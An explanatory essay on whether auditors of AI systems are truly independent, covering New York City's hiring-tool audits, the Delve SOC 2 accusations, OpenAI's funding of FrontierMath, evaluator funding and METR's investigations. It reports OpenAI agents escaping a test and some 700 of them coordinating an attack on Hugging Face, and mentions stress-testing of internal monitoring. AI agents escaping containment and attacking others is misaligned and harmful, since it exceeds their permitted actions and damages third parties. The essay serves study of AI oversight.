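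A second auditor who follows the same contract will also miss whatever the contract leaves out. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be free to widen the scope when they find something unexpected. For the same reason, someone other than the client would need to set the second auditor's scope.

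## How audits of AI systems have held up in practice

Nobody has run a trial like Gujarat's on AI auditors, so the evidence comes from individual cases. None of the best-known cases involves a proven false report. New York City has barely enforced its law on hiring tools. The makers of a leading mathematics benchmark and the groups that test the most advanced models have disclosed conflicts of interest, in one case late. The most serious accusation, which is unproven, is that a compliance company called Delve sold fabricated security audits.

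### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required New York City employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The employer, or the company that sells the tool, picks and pays the auditor. For each race and sex, the auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the tool's selection rate for that group divided by its rate for the group with the highest rate. Employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

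*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law leaves many decisions to the auditor, including how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit can also leave out data from certain periods if the summary discloses this. Suppose a tool selects 40% of men every year, but 24% of women in the first year and 36% in the second, with equal numbers applying each year. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.75 over both years but 0.9 for the second year alone, so an employer could accurately report 0.9 by auditing only the second year and disclosing that it did so.

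Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students check 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that should tell applicants about the tool. The other employers hadn't necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where an employer posts nothing and outsiders can't tell whether it is exempt or breaking the law.

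Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may not have published them. Suppose 100 employers commission audits from honest auditors, and half get a ratio below 0.8. If 90% of that half then decide that the law doesn't apply to them and don't publish, while everyone else does, only 5 of the 55 published audits will show a ratio below 0.8.

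New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is supposed to catch employers that fail to publish a required audit. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, where the department had found one. The department had particular trouble with employers that hadn't disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit, according to the comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

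Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department also did a poor job of reviewing the audits that employers did publish, and that it has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. Better enforcement would probably produce more audits, but not necessarily more informative ones. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list the reliability of the data and the coverage of demographic groups among the problems they met when automating the required tests. They work for an auditing company that sells compliance software, so they too have a commercial interest in the subject.

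### The accusations against Delve

Many AI start-ups show customers a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor gives an opinion on how well the company protects data. Getting one normally takes six to twelve months. Delve, a start-up valued at $300 million, promised one in days, according to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*. Clients paid Delve to collect the evidence and get them through the audit.

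In 2026 an anonymous writer, DeepDelver, published leaked reports in *Delve* and accused the company Delve of listing security measures on its clients' public pages that the clients had never put in place. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* recounts further accusations that Delve wrote auditors' conclusions in advance, invented evidence and sent clients to Indian firms posing as American ones. According to WeMoral, 493 of 494 reports were nearly identical and contained the same typo.

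Delve denies all this. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the allegations "falsified" and "AI-generated", Infinity Compliance reports. The company attributes the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc. A mistake in a template would appear in every report, so that could explain the typo, but not identical test results at companies with different systems. The best way to settle the matter would be to check whether the auditors kept dated records of the tests they ran at each client.

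The start-up investor Y Combinator has cut ties with Delve, and a class action has followed, but neither proves fraud. If the main accusations are true, Delve wrote the auditor's conclusions for clients who were paying it to get them through the audit. That would be clear misconduct, and closely in line with Delve's incentives.

DeepDelver named several AI companies as Delve clients, including Lovable, Bland and Cluely. Inc. reports that Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x announced they were moving to Delve's competitors, while Infinity Compliance reports that Lovable said it is not a Delve customer. Both could be true if Lovable had already left. A start-up might have believed it was buying a real audit, but a law firm that gave the start-up confidential files because of the certificate would still be exposed. Even a genuine SOC 2 report covers only how a company handles data, so it is not evidence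 that the company's AI gives safe or accurate answers.

### OpenAI's funding of a mathematics benchmark

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research nonprofit Epoch AI released in November 2024. When OpenAI announced its o3 model soon afterwards, it reported a score of just over 25%, while earlier models had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). The public learned only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

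Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms of its arrangement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It could see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could publish results for any company's models but needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. Epoch asked before the November launch but received permission only ahead of the o3 announcement.

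The contract doesn't excuse all the secrecy. Epoch acknowledges that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know an AI company was sponsoring the work, and that it could have told them. Some might have refused or asked for more money if they had known. Epoch apologised and promised to disclose sponsors and data access from the start.

No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. Its promise not to was only verbal, as Epoch's statement quoted in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* shows, and when OpenAI announced the score, outsiders could not check whether it had kept that promise. The 50 reserved problems now provide a weak check. Suppose a model can solve 25% of unseen problems, and leaked solutions raise its score on the other 250 to 35%. With only 50 reserved problems, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 13 points, so this 10-point gap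 wouldn't prove cheating, though cheating on a larger scale would show up clearly.

Epoch AI now discloses much more. *Our funding* lists contracts with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, including a 2026 audit of FrontierMath's data for OpenAI. Most of Epoch's money comes from donors, one of which gave $22.7 million in October 2026, so it depends less on any one developer than those contracts might suggest. Epoch also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, which gives it a stake in the industry's success, but it is unlikely to profit from favouring one company's score because its portfolio is diversified.

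### Who funds the evaluators of frontier models

Groups that test the most advanced AI models fund their work in different ways. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, relies on donations. It takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, earlier described a looser policy under which METR would accept donations from some of those employees as long as those donations made up less than half of its funding.

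METR accepts free use of AI companies' models. It used about $400,000 worth in one investigation of OpenAI in 2026. It could have paid for this itself, since the amount is under 1% of the roughly $71 million in commitments it raised in the six months to August 2026. But it can't buy access to unreleased models or private records.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, charges developers the market rate. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay. Apollo does not accept fees that depend on the result, or separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it. A client can still hire a different evaluator next time.

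The UK AI Security Institute is a government body with more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. Developers cannot cut its budget, but their participation in outside testing is voluntary, so it too needs their cooperation. The institute also helps fund METR, so agreement between the two about a model is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between two fully independent auditors. METR earns a small part of its income from advising the European AI Office, which regulates some of the companies whose goodwill METR needs.

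Most evaluators get far less access and time than METR does. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators usually have the same access as ordinary users and rarely get more than a few weeks to test. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testing without naming who did it, so poor work would not damage the testers' public reputations.

### What developers can keep out of a report

In early 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and read the model's raw reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which confidential facts METR could use in the public *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it, although some earlier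 agreements had given them that right.

The four companies in METR's pilot could leave without anyone being told, at any point before they approved the use of their information. Suppose five developers join a study like this, each has a 20% chance of a damaging finding, and any that gets one withdraws. There is a 67% chance that at least one will withdraw without readers of the public report ever knowing. All four companies in the pilot stayed, but METR had to write its private reports knowing that they might leave.

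METR is unusually frank about how its need for good relations with the companies affected its work. It set a fairly high bar for challenging their redactions, left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. A careful evaluator would drop weak claims anyway, but readers can't see the borderline cases, where goodwill may have decided whether a claim was included.

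METR's investigation of a hacking incident better shows what such an arrangement can uncover. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR took no payment, and OpenAI decided the scope and could remove any non-public information except the broad terms of the deal.

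The result was still embarrassing for OpenAI. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Until then, the public account had involved one or two agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, then invited the team back twice, the second time to provide fuller records after METR pointed out gaps.

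The scope of METR's report excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent another attack, so customers couldn't tell from the report whether the problem was fixed. OpenAI also limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report. METR admits it knew the report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected how it drafted and redacted the report, but it stands by its conclusions.

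OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* mentions METR's work and the security company CrowdStrike, which OpenAI engaged to validate key findings. METR didn't see the report before publication or check its claims, so METR's involvement isn't an endorsement of OpenAI's whole account.

To limit the harm from redactions, METR states at the top of each of these reports whether a company removed anything important to METR's conclusions without METR being able to say so in the text. This makes it harder for a developer to hide that an important fact is missing, even if the fact itself stays secret. METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

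Auditors have continued to gain deeper access in some respects. A METR employee and a Redwood researcher spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring, and METR published the results in October 2026.

### A critical review that didn't end the relationship

In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's report didn't adequately support that claim. The report relied partly on a survey about how the model was used inside the company, which METR considered too small and too loosely worded to show much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which may have been a simple mistake.

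METR still agreed with the conclusion, because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research. It published its original review next to an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers could see what the report had looked like before the criticism. For an earlier review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR (2026) worked from an unredacted copy, which lets an evaluator judge whether the public version leaves out anything important.

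METR doesn't seem to have lost access because of its criticism. It later tested Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September, and reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report in October and November. This is encouraging evidence that an evaluator can publish an unwelcome finding and be invited back. But METR had criticised the argument while accepting its conclusion. Nobody knows how a developer would react to an evaluator who publicly said that a finished model was too dangerous to release.

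### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

An evaluator also needs the company's employees to feel free to answer its questions. In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for what it called a "breach of trust". Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

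Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he added that OpenAI had given him no details and put nothing in writing, and that he believed the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave Balesni a similar reason, that he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies.

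OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". According to press reports collected in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, it also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. It hasn't publicly explained what they did. Companies sometimes have legal reasons for not discussing dismissals, so the lack of an explanation doesn't show that the researchers are right.

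The public evidence can't settle whether this was retaliation or ordinary discipline. Either could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, because they don't know which conversations might get them fired. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three asked the company to spell out how staff may work with outside safety groups. They also asked it to keep the promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, had made in September to give outside evaluators more access. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. With written rules, an employee could show that a conversation was allowed, and the company could point to the rule that someone had broken.

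### Who would choose and pay the auditor

Current rules and proposals differ in how much control they leave with the audited company. The table compares New York City's law with the main schemes for frontier AI. Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. California's SB 53 and New York State's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

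| Scheme | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who sees the report | Penalty if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Employer or tool seller | Employer or tool seller | The public, in summary | None specified for the auditor |
| EU code of practice | Developer | Developer, in practice | The EU's AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary | Fines on the developer under the AI Act |
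| California's SB 53 | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer, if it wants an audit | The public learns how far outsiders were involved | Up to $1 million per violation, on the developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer, if it wants an audit | The public sees the developer's own disclosures | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations, on the developer |
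| Brundage and colleagues' proposal | Not settled, but with limits on shopping for a lenient auditor | Not settled, but preferably not the developer | Directors and executives in full, regulators in some cases, the public in summary | Loss of accreditation |

All four schemes already in force or signed into law leave the choice of auditor to the company, and any penalties fall on the company. This makes them more like Gujarat's old system than its reformed one.

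The EU code goes furthest towards making outside evaluation compulsory. Developers who sign it must have independent evaluators test their models, including after release, unless they can't find qualified ones. Specialists are so scarce that this claim will sometimes be true. A regulator could check this by keeping a list of qualified evaluators and asking whether the developer had approached them. Brundage and colleagues report that Meta and the Chinese developers hadn't signed by January 2026, so the requirement didn't apply to them.

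The EU also has much larger fines than California. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million under the Act, but at most $1 million for a single false statement in California.

California and New York don't require an outside audit. A developer can comply with California's disclosure rule by stating that no outsider took part. According to Brundage and colleagues, the state laws also leave out social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots, which the EU code partly covers.

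Brundage and colleagues offer the most detailed plan for making auditors independent. Lead author Miles Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that promotes audits of frontier AI. The paper calls for public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a body that can inspect auditors' work and revoke their accreditation. It says that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst and report accordingly. It also suggests that lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing.

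Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance. At the first, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. They count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic sabotage report among the first audits to reach this level. The second requires more private information and a look at the whole company. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the developer, for example by tracking its computing power to detect undisclosed models. They say the top two levels aren't yet feasible. Until they are, a developer determined to hide something could fool even an independent auditor.

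The plan still lacks a way to pay for audits, though Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on that by the end of 2026. Several of them work for METR, Apollo and other organisations that would benefit if the law required more audits. That is a good reason for someone else to help design the system, though it doesn't make their argument wrong.

None of these schemes clearly covers audits that a developer abandons. Even in California, a company that withdrew from a study like METR's pilot could probably keep that secret, because the law requires disclosures about particular models and METR's study assessed whole companies. Lawmakers could fix this without much burden by requiring developers to register each outside assessment when it begins and later report whether they completed it.
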